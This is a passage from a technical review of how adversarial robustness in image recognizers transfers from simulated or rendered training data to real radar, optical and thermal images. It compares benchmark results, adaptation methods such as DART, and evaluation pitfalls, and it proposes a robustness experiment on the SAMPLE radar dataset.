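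Speckle in ground clutter affects how easily an attack can be seen. The amplitude of speckled ground often follows a Rayleigh distribution, whose standard deviation is about 52% of its mean. If measured ground has a mean brightness of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, its standard deviation is about 0.026, close to a perturbation limit of 8/255 (0.031), so an attacker's pattern would be hard to pick out from the speckle. On simulated ground with half as much variation, the same pattern would be more than twice as strong as the speckle.

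It isn't clear which domain this favors. A network that has learned to ignore small changes on smooth simulated ground may also ignore them on speckled ground, but the unfamiliar speckle may push some measured images close to an error even before an attack.

The choice of norm also matters. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the Euclidean budget of 2 that Camus and colleagues used in 2022 lets an attacker turn four black pixels fully white, much like bolting a few reflectors to the vehicle. A maximum-norm budget of 8/255 rules out such large changes to any pixel, but changing all 16,384 pixels of a 128 × 128 image by the full amount produces a perturbation with a Euclidean size of about 4. A network trained against one of these attacks may be vulnerable to the other. Some attacks fit neither budget. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) warps the image instead of changing its brightness directly, and on MSTAR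 it fooled eight networks 78.62% of the time on average, compared with 72.95% for PGD.

Defining attack budgets in physical terms avoids much of this trouble. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) argues that pixel norms suit radar poorly and describes perturbations as added scatterers, points that reflect radar as small metal parts would. In *FACTUAL*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained recognizers against both a pixel budget of 8/255 and a budget of three scatterers on the target. Peng and colleagues used three scatterers computed from simulated data to attack four recognizers on 100 measured images. The attack fooled them on an average of 26% of the images, and an improved method raised this to 35%. Simulated and measured data therefore seem to share weaknesses under a physical budget too.

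Other researchers set the limits elsewhere in the imaging process. In *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), which concerns forming an image rather than recognizing a vehicle, a second radar attacks by transmitting a signal that adds a false but physically plausible target. *SAR ATR Performance Evaluation on Spatially Perturbed Synthetically Generated Signatures* randomly moves the corner points of a 3D model before simulating its image, rather than modeling an attacker, so one could state the limit in centimeters.

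A reflector of a given size adds the same echo to a simulated scene and a real one, however the software later adjusts the brightness. A physical budget also rules out patterns that no object could produce, such as sharp differences between neighboring ground pixels that the radar's blur would smooth away. However, it does not cover an intruder who alters the image files. It also makes the strongest attack harder to find, because the attacker must search over positions and strengths, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness. A good experiment would use both kinds of budget.

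### The missing experiment

SAMPLE already contains the simulated and measured images needed to test whether adversarial robustness learned in simulation carries over to measured data. Inkawhich and colleagues did much of the work in 2021, when they adversarially trained 100 networks per setting on the simulated images. To complete the test, they would have had to attack those networks on the measured images.

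1. Adversarially train a network on the 806 simulated training images, and train a second network of the same design on them without attacks.
2. Adversarially train a control of the same design on the 806 measured training images.
3. Use one fixed brightness scale for all images and several budgets, such as 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255.
4. Measure clean and robust accuracy on both images of the 539 test pairs, which gives the four numbers C_sim, R_sim, C_meas and R_meas.
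5. Check that the attack is strong enough on each kind of image.
6. Repeat the training at least 20 times from different random starting points.

In step 4, the attacker must compute each perturbation on the image under attack, using the gradients of the network under test. Adding perturbations computed on the simulated image to the matching measured image would test only whether they transfer. Because they transfer only partially, the recognizer would look more robust than it is.

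The network trained without attacks shows whether adversarial training raised robust accuracy on measured images at all. The control, trained on measured images, shows how much of the drop in robust accuracy from simulated to measured images is due to the training data, since measured images might be harder to defend whatever the training data. Suppose the adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 70% on simulated images and 35% on measured ones, while the control reaches 55% on measured ones. Then 15 points of the 35-point drop would remain even with measured training data, and only the other 20 would be due to training on simulated images.

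AutoAttack is a sensible minimum for step 5. Robust accuracy should also approach zero as the budget grows, since an attacker who can change every pixel freely can replace the vehicle with another one. If accuracy levels off at 30%, the attack has failed. Perturbations computed on other networks provide another check, because they should rarely succeed on an image where the direct attack did not. The tester should run these checks separately on simulated and measured images, as an attack that is weak on only one of them would create a false drop in accuracy or hide a real one.

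The experiment needs repeating because training on so few images gives unstable results. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of about 6 points between runs, as clean accuracy did for Kim and colleagues, an average over 20 runs would be accurate to about 3 points either way, and an average over 100 runs to about 1 point. The tester should compute both drops within each run and compare them, so that a run with unusually poor training affects both. More runs can't remove the uncertainty from having only 539 test pairs. Repeating the experiment with MOCEM training images and the 3,203 MSTAR test images would reduce that uncertainty, and would also show what happens when the 3D models are wrong and the vehicles are off center.

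The margin model from the theory section gives a rough forecast for the three MSTAR networks that Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained, based on their clean and robust accuracies. If the networks' clean accuracy fell to 76.78%, the figure for ResNet18 with adversarial training on SAMPLE's simulated images, and only the mean margin changed, robust accuracy at 8/255 would fall to about 29% for Attn-CNN, 50% for AlexNet and 54% for Two-Stream. Clean accuracy would drop by 16 to 21 points and robust accuracy by 26 to 46.

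The forecast combines different networks and datasets, so the individual figures could be far off, but the experiment can still test it. If robust accuracy were much higher than forecast, the margins would probably have become more spread out on measured images, as they did in the invented example. If it were much lower, many measured images that the recognizer still classified correctly would be closer to an error than a simple shift of the mean predicts.

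## Optical and infrared experiments: rendered images for training, real images for testing

Researchers working with ordinary color images have come much closer to the experiment that radar research lacks. They have adversarially trained networks on computer renderings of everyday objects and then attacked those networks on real photographs. The objects are civilian, but the tests directly measure robust accuracy on real images.

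### The VisDA-2017 images

Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017), in *VisDA*, describe the dataset used in most of this work. It has twelve classes: aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars, horses, knives, motorcycles, people, plants, skateboards, trains and trucks. For training, the team rendered 1,907 3D models from 20 camera angles and four lighting directions, producing 152,397 images. For testing, the team cropped 55,388 objects from photographs in Microsoft COCO, a public image collection, leaving out any crop less than 70 pixels high or wide.

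Unlike SAMPLE, VisDA does not pair photographs with renderings of the same object from the same angle, so a drop in accuracy reflects different objects, viewpoints and backgrounds as well as errors in the rendering. In this respect, VisDA resembles the harder radar test, which trains on MOCEM images and tests on MSTAR.

The gap between accuracy on renderings and on photographs is large even without an attacker. Peng, Usman and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older image-recognition network, on part of the renderings. It classified 99.92% of the remaining renderings correctly but only 28.12% of the photographs, averaged over the twelve classes. The same network reached about 87% when trained on photographs. A much larger network, ResNeXt-152, reached 41.21% after training on renderings.

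These networks learned from real photographs as well as renderings. AlexNet and every entry in the team's public competition started with weights trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs. Peng, Usman and colleagues point out that this made the task considerably easier. Radar developers have no equivalent collection, and the team notes that fields such as medical imaging don't either.

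### Robust accuracy on photographs

Wang and colleagues, whose bound on adversarial error appeared in the theory section, ran adversarial tests on VisDA in both directions, from renderings to photographs and the reverse. They used ResNet50 networks, also with ImageNet weights, and a maximum-norm budget of 2/255, a quarter of the 8/255 common in radar tests. They trained with 5-step PGD attacks and tested with 20-step PGD and AutoAttack on a tenth of the photographs, about 5,500 images, averaging three runs.

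The table shows clean accuracy and robust accuracy under AutoAttack. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between a network's predictions for an image and its perturbed version. The last two methods also train on unlabeled images of the kind used for testing.

| Training method | Renderings to photographs: clean | Renderings to photographs: robust | Photographs to renderings: clean | Photographs to renderings: robust |
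|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on labeled images | 19.0% | 17.2% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| TRADES on labeled images | 18.6% | 16.4% | 54.4% | 41.3% |
| Ordinary domain adaptation | 67.4% | 0.0% | 78.6% | 0.0% |
| DART | 69.5% | 57.5% | 87.3% | 85.1% |

### Why 19% is probably the share of cars

Adversarial training on renderings gives a clean accuracy on photographs of almost exactly 18.8%. A network that answered "car" every time would score the same, because 10,401 of the 55,388 photographs show cars. The high ratio of robust to clean accuracy, 0.91 compared with 0.83 for DART, is therefore not enough to show that the training succeeded.

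Such a network would keep the same accuracy under attack, like the recognizer that answers "T-72" to everything. The adversarially trained network did slightly worse, at 17.2%, so its high ratio does not show that it is robust.

This explanation is an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not report how often the network predicted each class, and a weak recognizer could reach 19% in other ways. But TRADES reached nearly the same accuracy, and no other class could account for it, since the next largest, motorcycles, makes up only 10.5% of the photographs. AlexNet's accuracy was also uneven after training on renderings. It recognized 52.2% of the cars but only 3.9% of the trucks, 3.7% of the bicycles and 2.9% of the people. Averaging accuracy over the classes would help test the explanation, because a network that always gives the same answer would then score one twelfth, or 8.3%.

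Networks trained on photographs and tested on renderings clearly recognized objects under attack. Their robust accuracy was 39.8%, while the largest class, motorcycles, makes up 11.4% of the renderings. Photographs probably make better training data for this purpose because they vary more. The renderings always show a whole object with a margin around it, while an object in a photograph may be partly hidden or surrounded by other things.

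How the team chose its networks may have contributed to the poor result on photographs. For each method, the team tried ten random training settings and kept the one that performed best on a separate set of labeled photographs. If the team judged performance by robust accuracy, a network that always answered "car" would have beaten one with a clean accuracy of 40% and a robust accuracy of 10%.

Adversarial training also seems to have greatly reduced clean accuracy, which is more surprising. Every network in the comparison started from one already adapted to unlabeled photographs, and such networks classified about 67% of photographs correctly. After adversarial training on renderings, accuracy fell to 19%. AlexNet, a much older network, did better on the same kind of task without adversarial training, with an overall accuracy of about 32% when its results are weighted by class size.

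In radar, adversarial training on simulated images raised clean accuracy on measured ones, by 16 points in the largest test on MOCEM images. ImageNet pretraining may explain the difference. A network with ImageNet weights already has features that suit real photographs, and adversarial training on renderings can overwrite them. The networks in the radar experiments had no comparable features learned from real radar images to lose. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the VisDA comparison doesn't include a ResNet50 trained on renderings with standard training.

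### How far each accuracy fell

Wang and colleagues also tested each network on new images from its training domain. They report these results only under PGD and only as an average of the two directions, so readers cannot calculate the drops from renderings to photographs separately, but the average drops are still informative. In the table, "same" means images from the training domain and "other" means those from the other domain.

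| Training method | Clean: same | Clean: other | Clean: drop | Robust: same | Robust: other | Robust: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 60.7% | 36.2% | 24.5 points (40%) | 47.8% | 29.8% | 18.0 points (38%) |
| TRADES | 72.2% | 36.5% | 35.7 points (49%) | 57.7% | 29.5% | 28.2 points (49%) |
| Adversarial training with ordinary adaptation | 82.8% | 57.2% | 25.6 points (31%) | 68.0% | 36.7% | 31.3 points (46%) |

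With adversarial training or TRADES alone, robust accuracy fell by fewer percentage points than clean accuracy, but by about the same proportion. These figures understate how much robustness a working recognizer would lose, because they include the networks that apparently labeled most photographs "car", and such networks lose little accuracy under attack.

The third method is more useful for this comparison. It perturbs only the labeled images and uses unperturbed images from the other domain for adaptation. Its clean accuracy on photographs was 48.0%, far higher than a network would get by always answering "car". Averaged over both directions, its robust accuracy fell more than its clean accuracy, both in percentage points and proportionally.

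The margin model from the theory section predicts this drop quite well. Assuming that only the mean margin changed between domains, it predicts a robust accuracy of about 38% for a clean accuracy of 57.2%, and the observed value was 36.7%. This agreement is limited evidence for the model, which describes one network on one distribution, because these figures are averages over two directions. The comparison also favors clean accuracy, because the network had seen unperturbed images from the other domain but no perturbed ones.

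When trained on renderings and tested on photographs, the third method had a robust accuracy of 24.1% under PGD and 18.5% under AutoAttack. A tester using only PGD would have concluded that the network did somewhat better than always giving the same answer, but under AutoAttack it did not.

### Computer-generated digits

A simpler test in the same study avoids the problem of constant answers. Wang and colleagues trained small networks, without ImageNet weights, on about 26,500 computer-generated images of digits against random backgrounds. They tested the networks on three collections of real digits, again with a budget of 2/255. MNIST and USPS contain scanned handwriting, and SVHN contains house numbers cut from street photographs.

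| Real test images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio R/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.6% | 94.3% | 0.98 |
| USPS | 97.3% | 93.2% | 0.96 |
| SVHN | 79.0% | 48.4% | 0.61 |

Robustness learned on generated images carried over almost completely to the scanned digits, where clean accuracy was also high. On house numbers, clean accuracy was noticeably lower and robust accuracy was much lower still.

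The study doesn't report these networks' accuracy on new generated digits, but it can be estimated from other networks in the study. Those adversarially trained on house numbers scored 94.8% clean and 90.4% robust on the generated digits, and networks trained on the generated digits should do at least about as well. Relative to those values, clean accuracy fell by about 16 points and robust accuracy by about 42 points on house numbers. The simple model, in which only the mean margin changes, predicts a robust accuracy of about 69%, so the actual drop was larger than predicted.

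Adversarial training still helped. A network with ordinary adaptation, trained on unlabeled house numbers but no attacks, had a robust accuracy of 36.3% on house numbers, 12 points less than the adversarially trained network that relied on generated digits. These results suggest that robustness partly carried over from generated to real images but fell by more than ordinary accuracy did. However, digits are much simpler than vehicles, and the generated ones did not come from a sensor model.

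### How DART uses unlabeled photographs

DART (Divergence Aware Adversarial Training) is a domain adaptation method for developers who have labeled simulated images and unlabeled real ones. It builds on DANN, an ordinary adaptation method that Wang and colleagues used as their baseline.

DANN divides the recognizer into a feature extractor g, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier f, which uses them to name the object. It adds a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell from the features whether an image is a rendering or a photograph, while g learns to produce features that make the discriminator fail. If g succeeds, f receives similar features for both kinds of image, and what it has learned from the labeled renderings also applies to photographs. The method is often called adversarial, but it involves no attacks on images, and the table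 shows that it provides no protection against them.

DART adds attacks to this scheme. It trains the recognizer to solve

min over g, f of { L(renderings, true labels) + max over perturbed photographs of [ λ₁Ω + λ₂L(photographs, pseudo-labels) ] }

Here L is the classification loss, Ω measures how easily the discriminator can separate the two kinds of image, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. A pseudo-label is a network's guess used in place of a true label. Training proceeds as follows.

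1. Train a network with DANN on labeled renderings and unlabeled photographs.
2. Use that network to assign a pseudo-label to every training photograph.
3. Draw equal numbers of renderings and photographs.
4. Perturb the photographs with PGD, within the budget, so that they become harder to classify and easier to tell apart from renderings.
5. Adjust g and f to classify both the renderings and the perturbed photographs correctly while making the two kinds of image harder to separate.
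6. Repeat steps 3 to 5. From time to time, measure the network's clean accuracy, and if it has improved, use the new network to reassign the pseudo-labels.

The developer can also perturb the renderings in step 3, but this made little difference to accuracy on photographs. DART reached 69.5% clean and 57.5% robust accuracy with unperturbed renderings, as shown in the table, and 69.0% and 56.9% with adversarial renderings.

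Ordinary adaptation had already reached 67.4% clean accuracy, so DART added 57.5 points of robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. It did so even though roughly a third of the initial pseudo-labels must have been wrong. Wrong labels evidently do less harm than one might expect, perhaps because the errors are scattered enough that the network can still learn the correct pattern from the majority.

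A military developer would struggle to meet the method's requirements. Wang and colleagues had about 44,000 unlabeled photographs for training, while the standard MSTAR training set has a few thousand measured images. They also used about 5,500 labeled photographs to choose the training settings and decide when to update the pseudo-labels. They acknowledge that results obtained this way are an upper bound on what developers without labeled real images could achieve.

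The perturbation budget was also small. The team did not repeat the VisDA tests at 8/255, but it did repeat its tests of networks trained on photographs and tested on paintings. Using the larger budget in both training and testing lowered DART's robust accuracy under PGD from 58.0% to 28.1% and its clean accuracy from 85.2% to 52.8%.

### Robustness stays with the images under attack

In the same study, Wang and colleagues tested a simpler method than DART. They adversarially trained a network on the photographs alone, using pseudo-labels from DANN. Its clean accuracy was 69.6% and its robust accuracy 57.5%, the same as DART's within the margin of error. This suggests that DART's success is not evidence that robustness carries over from renderings to photographs.

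The renderings mattered in both methods because the pseudo-labels ultimately depended on them, but the networks learned to withstand attacks on real photographs by training on attacked real photographs. DART's extra parts did help when the network was trained on generated digits and tested on handwritten digits pasted onto pieces of photographs. In that test, removing the discriminator term cut robust accuracy from 66.5% to 44.8%, and removing the pseudo-label term cut it to 53.3%.

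The accuracies on both domains show the same pattern more directly. The next table again averages over the two directions of VisDA, with robust accuracy measured under PGD. The labeled images come from the source domain, and the unlabeled ones come from the domain the network has to adapt to.

| Images perturbed in training | Labeled domain: clean | Labeled domain: robust | Unlabeled domain: clean | Unlabeled domain: robust |
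|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled only (adversarial training with adaptation) | 82.8% | 68.0% | 57.2% | 36.7% |
| Unlabeled only (DART) | 80.9% | 38.6% | 78.4% | 71.7% |
| Both (DART with adversarial labeled images) | 77.8% | 64.3% | 77.6% | 70.9% |

Robust accuracy was high in whichever domain supplied the perturbed training images and much lower in the other. DART had almost the same clean accuracy in both domains, 80.9% and 78.4%, but its robust accuracy was 33 points lower on the labeled images, even though it trained on them with correct labels. This is the clearest sign in the optical experiments that robustness depends more on the training images than clean accuracy does.

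For a radar developer, unlabeled measured images may therefore improve robustness more than additional simulated ones. They are easier to obtain than labeled images because nobody has to identify the vehicles in them. The VisDA experiments used tens of thousands of unlabeled images, so it is unknown whether a few hundred would be enough.

### Other methods for robust adaptation

Several teams had tried to combine adaptation and robustness before DART. In *Exploring Adversarially Robust Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022), Lo and Patel introduced ARTUDA, which resembles a combination of DANN and TRADES. Since the real images have no labels, the attacker tries to change the network's prediction, and the network learns to keep that prediction stable. ARTUDA also brings the features of labeled images closer to those of both unperturbed and perturbed unlabeled images. Lo and Patel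 tested it with five attacks, three datasets including VisDA, and three adaptation methods.

SRoUDA, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2023, relies on pseudo-labels instead. It alternates between adversarial training on pseudo-labeled real images and improving the network that supplies the labels. Wang and colleagues ran both methods on VisDA under the same conditions as DART.

| Method, renderings to photographs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
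|---|---|---|
| ARTUDA | 45.2% | 31.9% |
| SRoUDA | 48.2% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial training on pseudo-labeled photographs | 69.6% | 57.5% |
| DART | 69.5% | 57.5% |

Both did far better under attack than adversarial training on renderings but lost about 20 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary adaptation. The comparison may be slightly unfair to SRoUDA, because Wang and colleagues gave every method the same image variations and left out the random masking that Zhu and colleagues had designed for it. Even so, the simple two-stage method beat both by more than 25 points of robust accuracy. Wang and colleagues note that earlier work had not tried this baseline.

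In November 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed a different method also called DART, for Disentangled Adversarial Robustness Training. It separates adaptation from adversarial training to avoid reinforcing wrong predictions, the problem mentioned in the theory section. The method first trains a network with any ordinary adaptation method and freezes it as a teacher. A second network, the student, then learns to match the teacher's predictions on unperturbed photographs even when the student's input is perturbed. Training gives less weight to photographs on which the teacher's predictions are less confident.

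Huang and colleagues report 80.1% clean accuracy and 74.8% accuracy under attack on VisDA, using an adaptation method called MCC. For comparison, they list 72.5% and 53.8% for MIRoUDA, a method from *Towards Trustworthy Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2024) that uses two networks and information theory to learn robust features from pseudo-labeled images.

The 74.8% reported by Huang and colleagues is not comparable with the 57.5% of Wang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues used a larger network, ResNet101, and averaged accuracy over the twelve classes. They also trained the student to resist attacks on the same photographs they used for testing, though without the true labels.

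Their attack was also weak. It was an iterated form of FGSM with a limit of 0.1 (about 25/255 if brightness runs from 0 to 1) and a step size of half that limit. The undefended MCC network still had an accuracy of 42.5% under this attack, whereas PGD at only 2/255 reduced the accuracy of an undefended network to 0.5% in Wang and colleagues' test. Results from such a weak attack cannot show how robust a defended network is.

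Huang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack on VisDA, but they did on other datasets. On photographs of office objects, their defense lost only a few points when they switched to AutoAttack. On DomainNet, a harder collection with 345 classes, it sometimes lost most of its apparent robustness. For networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs, accuracy under attack fell from 48.7% to 14.6%. The drop on VisDA could be anywhere between these two cases.

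### Driving scenes and military vehicles

The gap in ordinary accuracy is similarly large for rendered driving scenes. In the VisDA competition's second task, a network had to label every pixel of a street scene with a class such as road, car or person. The training images were 24,966 frames from the computer game *Grand Theft Auto V*, and the first set of real images came from Cityscapes, a collection of dashboard-camera photographs from European cities. The usual score is intersection over union, the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover.

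Peng, Usman and colleagues report an average score of 21.4% for a network trained on the game and 64.0% for one trained on real street scenes. Training on the game instead of real scenes lowered the score for trucks from 46.9% to 9.4% and for buses from 58.0% to 5.0%, but for cars only from 90.5% to 67.5%. None of these tests included an attacker. Yang and colleagues later designed a defense for adapted networks of this kind. Wang and colleagues describe it as focusing on black-box attacks, in which the attacker cannot see the network's weights. Such attacks are usually weaker than direct ones, so testing with them can overstate robust accuracy.

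The military optical study closest to this subject also concerns ordinary accuracy. Fokkinga and colleagues, whose Blender renderings appeared in the first section, tested detectors on real photographs to see whether an image generator could improve training. Their photographs would suit an adversarial test, but with only 449 images, a measured accuracy near 50% would have a sampling error of almost 5 percentage points either way.

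In practice, someone attacking an optical recognizer might paint a pattern on a vehicle rather than alter the image file. A pixel budget of 2/255 does not describe this attack, because paint can change a pixel by nearly the full brightness range but only on part of the image. DART's robust accuracy on VisDA is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle camouflage or a printed patch.

### What simulated thermal images leave out

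Liiv and colleagues' drone study, described in the first section, tested thermal detectors only on unperturbed images, so it did not measure robustness. But the physics of thermal imaging gives some reasons to expect lower robust accuracy when a simulator leaves out physical effects.

Temperature is the most obvious difficulty. A vehicle's thermal image depends on whether its engine has been running, how long it has been in the sun, and which parts are in shadow. At some times of day the vehicle and the ground reach the same temperature, and the contrast between them vanishes or reverses. A network that learned from simulated vehicles with hot engines could misread such an image even without an attack. Adversarial training does not make a network robust to these changes, because they are many times larger than a typical perturbation budget.

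More subtly, the atmosphere reduces contrast by absorbing part of the heat radiation on its way to the camera. Suppose a vehicle is 4 °C warmer than the ground, and the camera spreads a range of 40 °C over 255 brightness levels. In a simulation without an atmosphere, the vehicle is about 25 levels brighter than the ground. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can darken the vehicle by 8 levels and brighten the ground by 8, leaving a difference of 9. If the real atmosphere halves the contrast, the difference is only about 13 levels before the attack, and the same attacker can erase it.

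The network might recognize both vehicles correctly without an attack. This is the case from the theory section in which all margins shrink in proportion, so robust accuracy falls while clean accuracy stays the same. An omission that does not lower clean accuracy could therefore seriously reduce robustness.

A typical uncooled thermal camera has random noise of around 0.05 °C, which is less than one brightness level on the 40 °C scale. But many cameras automatically stretch the contrast to suit each scene. If the scene spans only 5 °C, the same noise amounts to about 2.5 levels, slightly more than the entire budget in the VisDA tests. Training on smooth simulated images would not expose a network to this noise, and the noise alone could use up part of the network's margin in the field.

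The stretching also changes the physical size of the attacker's budget, as scaling by the brightest pixel does in radar images. A perturbation of 2/255 corresponds to about 0.3 °C in the wide scene and 0.04 °C in the narrow one. A fair comparison between simulated and measured images would convert both to temperatures and state the budget in degrees.

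## Large comparisons of clean and robust accuracy under other changes of data

Few of the experiments described so far measured all four accuracies, but researchers working with photographs have done so for hundreds of networks. Their tests switch from one collection of images to another, or from clear images to blurred ones, rather than from simulated data to measured data. Still, if robust accuracy falls further than clean accuracy under many different changes, it will probably do so between simulation and measurement too.

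### 706 networks and 23 changes of data

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested 706 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained, under 23 changes of data. Most of the networks recognize the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and 56 recognize the classes of ImageNet. Eight of the changes replace the test images with new collections that have the same classes, including artistic renditions of the objects. The other 15 corrupt the original test images with noise, blur, weather effects or digital effects such as reduced contrast, each at five strengths. As in SAMPLE's pairs, a corrupted image and its original show the same object from the same viewpoint.

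AutoAttack would have taken too long for 80 tests per network, so the team used MM5, an attack about 32 times as fast. On unchanged data, its results differed from AutoAttack's by only 0.16 points on average.

Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained against a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, and by 20 points for those trained against a Euclidean budget of 0.5. For ImageNet networks, with a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, it fell by 27 points. The table gives accuracies, averaged over the changes of data, for three networks from the version published in 2024.

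| Network | Clean: before | Clean: after | Robust: before | Robust: after | Share of clean lost | Share of robust lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, most robust | 93.2% | 76.0% | 70.7% | 44.4% | 18% | 37% |
| CIFAR-10, least robust listed | 83.3% | 64.9% | 43.3% | 25.3% | 22% | 42% |
| ImageNet, most robust | 78.9% | 45.8% | 59.8% | 23.6% | 42% | 61% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network lost 26 points of robust accuracy and 17 of clean accuracy. The least robust one lost about 18 points of each. In both networks, robust accuracy fell by roughly twice the percentage that clean accuracy did, relative to its starting value.

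The paper's three main results tables list all four accuracies for 59 networks. All 59 lost a larger share of their robust accuracy than of their clean accuracy, and 45 also lost more percentage points of robust accuracy than of clean accuracy. Of the other 14, 13 were ImageNet networks that started with robust accuracies below 53% and so had fewer points to lose.

Li and colleagues warn of diminishing returns because the networks that were most robust before the change lost the most robustness. They report that the top CIFAR-10 network lost 30 points and the bottom one lost 18, but those figures also include tests with unfamiliar attacks on unchanged images. For changes of data alone, the losses were 26 and 18 points. The top network lost a smaller share of its robustness than the bottom one and remained far more robust.

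### A straight line from robustness before to robustness after

For most changes of data, robust accuracy after the change is close to a linear function of robust accuracy before it:

R_after ≈ a · R_before + b

The two CIFAR-10 networks in the table give a ≈ 0.70 and b ≈ −4.9 points. For another network in the paper, with a robust accuracy of 52.6% before the change, this line predicts 31.8% afterwards, and the actual figure was 31.6%. Li and colleagues fitted a separate line for each change of data, and in most cases the line explained over 90% of the variation between networks.

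A slope of 0.70 means that a 10-point gain in robust accuracy on familiar data becomes a gain of about 7 points on the changed data. The slopes for robust accuracy were much lower than those for clean accuracy. Under fog on ImageNet, the slope was only about 0.1, so about a tenth of the improvement carried over.

Li and colleagues used the lines to estimate an upper limit on R_after by setting R_before to 100%. The limit was 66% for the first group of CIFAR-10 networks, 71% for the second and 43% for ImageNet. The line through just two networks gives 65%, close to the estimate for their group.

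These limits are uncertain because no network comes near 100% before the change, and because they depend on fitting a straight line to raw percentages. Earlier work on clean accuracy applied a nonlinear transformation first. The limit disappears if both accuracies are transformed with Φ⁻¹, the function used in the theory section, before a line is drawn through the same two networks. Perfect robustness before the change then implies perfect robustness after it. For a network with a robust accuracy of 90% before the change, both lines still predict a large drop, to 58% with the raw line and 66% with the transformed line.

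For CIFAR-10 networks, clean accuracy before the data changed showed no clear relation to robust accuracy afterward, partly because networks differ in how much clean accuracy they give up for robustness. CARD-Deck, which led a public ranking for accuracy on corrupted images, is an extreme case. Its clean accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 83.5%, but its robust accuracy was 1.0% before the change and 0.5% after it. Similarly, domain randomization that improves a radar network's clean accuracy on measured images won't necessarily make the network robust.

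Developers may be able to estimate robust accuracy on measured images without labeling them. Li and colleagues attacked pairs of robust networks and recorded how often the two networks in a pair gave the same answer. Agreement after the change of data was also linearly related to agreement before it, and the line explained 99% of the variation for one new image collection and 95% for one type of noise. A method that predicts clean accuracy from such agreement may therefore work for robust accuracy too, though it needs a collection of trained networks.

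### Noise, fog and low contrast

The average loss of robust accuracy under noise was fairly small, at 12 points for impulse noise, 9 for Gaussian noise and 8 for shot noise, but one network lost 43, 46 and 38 points respectively. Li and colleagues saw a similar but milder collapse in networks trained with certain image alterations, such as those chosen by the program AutoAugment, and in others trained with one particular recipe. They did not find the cause. The training method alone does not explain the worst case, because three other networks trained with the same method did not collapse.

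Average clean accuracy did not reveal the collapse. The network that collapsed started with 88.1% clean and 60.9% robust accuracy, and another started with 88.2% and 60.1%. Averaged over the changes of data, their clean accuracies were 69.4% and 69.8%, and their robust accuracies were 35.1% and 38.2%. The robust accuracies differed by only about three points because averaging over all the changes hid most of the collapse under noise.

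This could matter for radar because the simulated SAMPLE images have too little speckle, so going from simulated to measured images is partly like adding noise. The averages suggest that a typical network would lose only some of its robustness this way, but a few networks might, like the exceptions, lose most of it while showing no problem in tests on simulated images. Radar speckle also differs from the noise in these tests, since it is stronger where the echo is stronger and the radar's blur spreads it over neighboring pixels. A developer could find such a loss before any measurements were available by adding realistic speckle to simulated test images and attacking them.

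Fog and reduced contrast were among the most harmful changes for CIFAR-10 networks, lowering robust accuracy by 30 and 32 points respectively. Both shrink the differences between object and background, so these losses support the previous section's concern about low-contrast thermal images.

### Training on several domains and testing on a new one

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained networks on several domains and tested them on an unseen one. PACS, for example, contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, so a network might learn from three styles and be tested on the fourth. OfficeHome also varies the style, VLCS combines older photograph collections, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife pictures from automatic cameras in different places. The team also used Camelyon17,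 a set of tissue images for tumor detection, and tested on images from an unseen hospital.

All the networks were ResNet-50s with ImageNet weights. The team trained them on a mixture of clean images and PGD attacks with a budget of 2/255, and tested them with AutoAttack. The last column of the table gives the robust accuracy that the margin model from the theory section predicts on the unseen domain if only the mean margin changes.

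| Dataset | Clean: seen | Clean: unseen | Robust: seen | Robust: unseen | Clean drop | Robust drop | Predicted robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.83% | 75.29% | 76.00% | 56.69% | 17.5 points (19%) | 19.3 points (25%) | 47% |
| OfficeHome | 72.04% | 52.19% | 52.32% | 34.03% | 19.9 points (28%) | 18.3 points (35%) | 32% |
| VLCS | 79.70% | 69.15% | 58.76% | 47.12% | 10.6 points (13%) | 11.6 points (20%) | 46% |
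| TerraIncognita | 71.62% | 27.53% | 52.85% | 3.96% | 44.1 points (62%) | 48.9 points (93%) | 14% |
| Camelyon17 | 95.31% | 91.41% | 83.33% | 61.04% | 3.9 points (4%) | 22.3 points (27%) | 74% |

Robust accuracy fell by a larger proportion than clean accuracy on all five datasets, and by more percentage points on all but OfficeHome. Clean accuracy fell by far the most on TerraIncognita, where almost no robustness remained. Camelyon17 may worry a developer more, because clean accuracy at the new hospital was nearly as good as before while robust accuracy fell by more than a quarter.

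The model's predictions for OfficeHome and VLCS were within about two points of the results. For the two CIFAR-10 networks discussed above, it predicted 41% and 23%, and the actual values were 44.4% and 25.3%. Its predictions were about 10 points too low for PACS, and about 10 and 13 points too high for TerraIncognita and Camelyon17. The radar forecast in an earlier section used the same model, so it could easily be off by 10 points or more in either direction.

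### Why one team says robustness generalizes and the other says it degrades

Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalizes to unseen domains, while Li and colleagues find that it degrades severely when the data change. These results are compatible because the teams make different comparisons.

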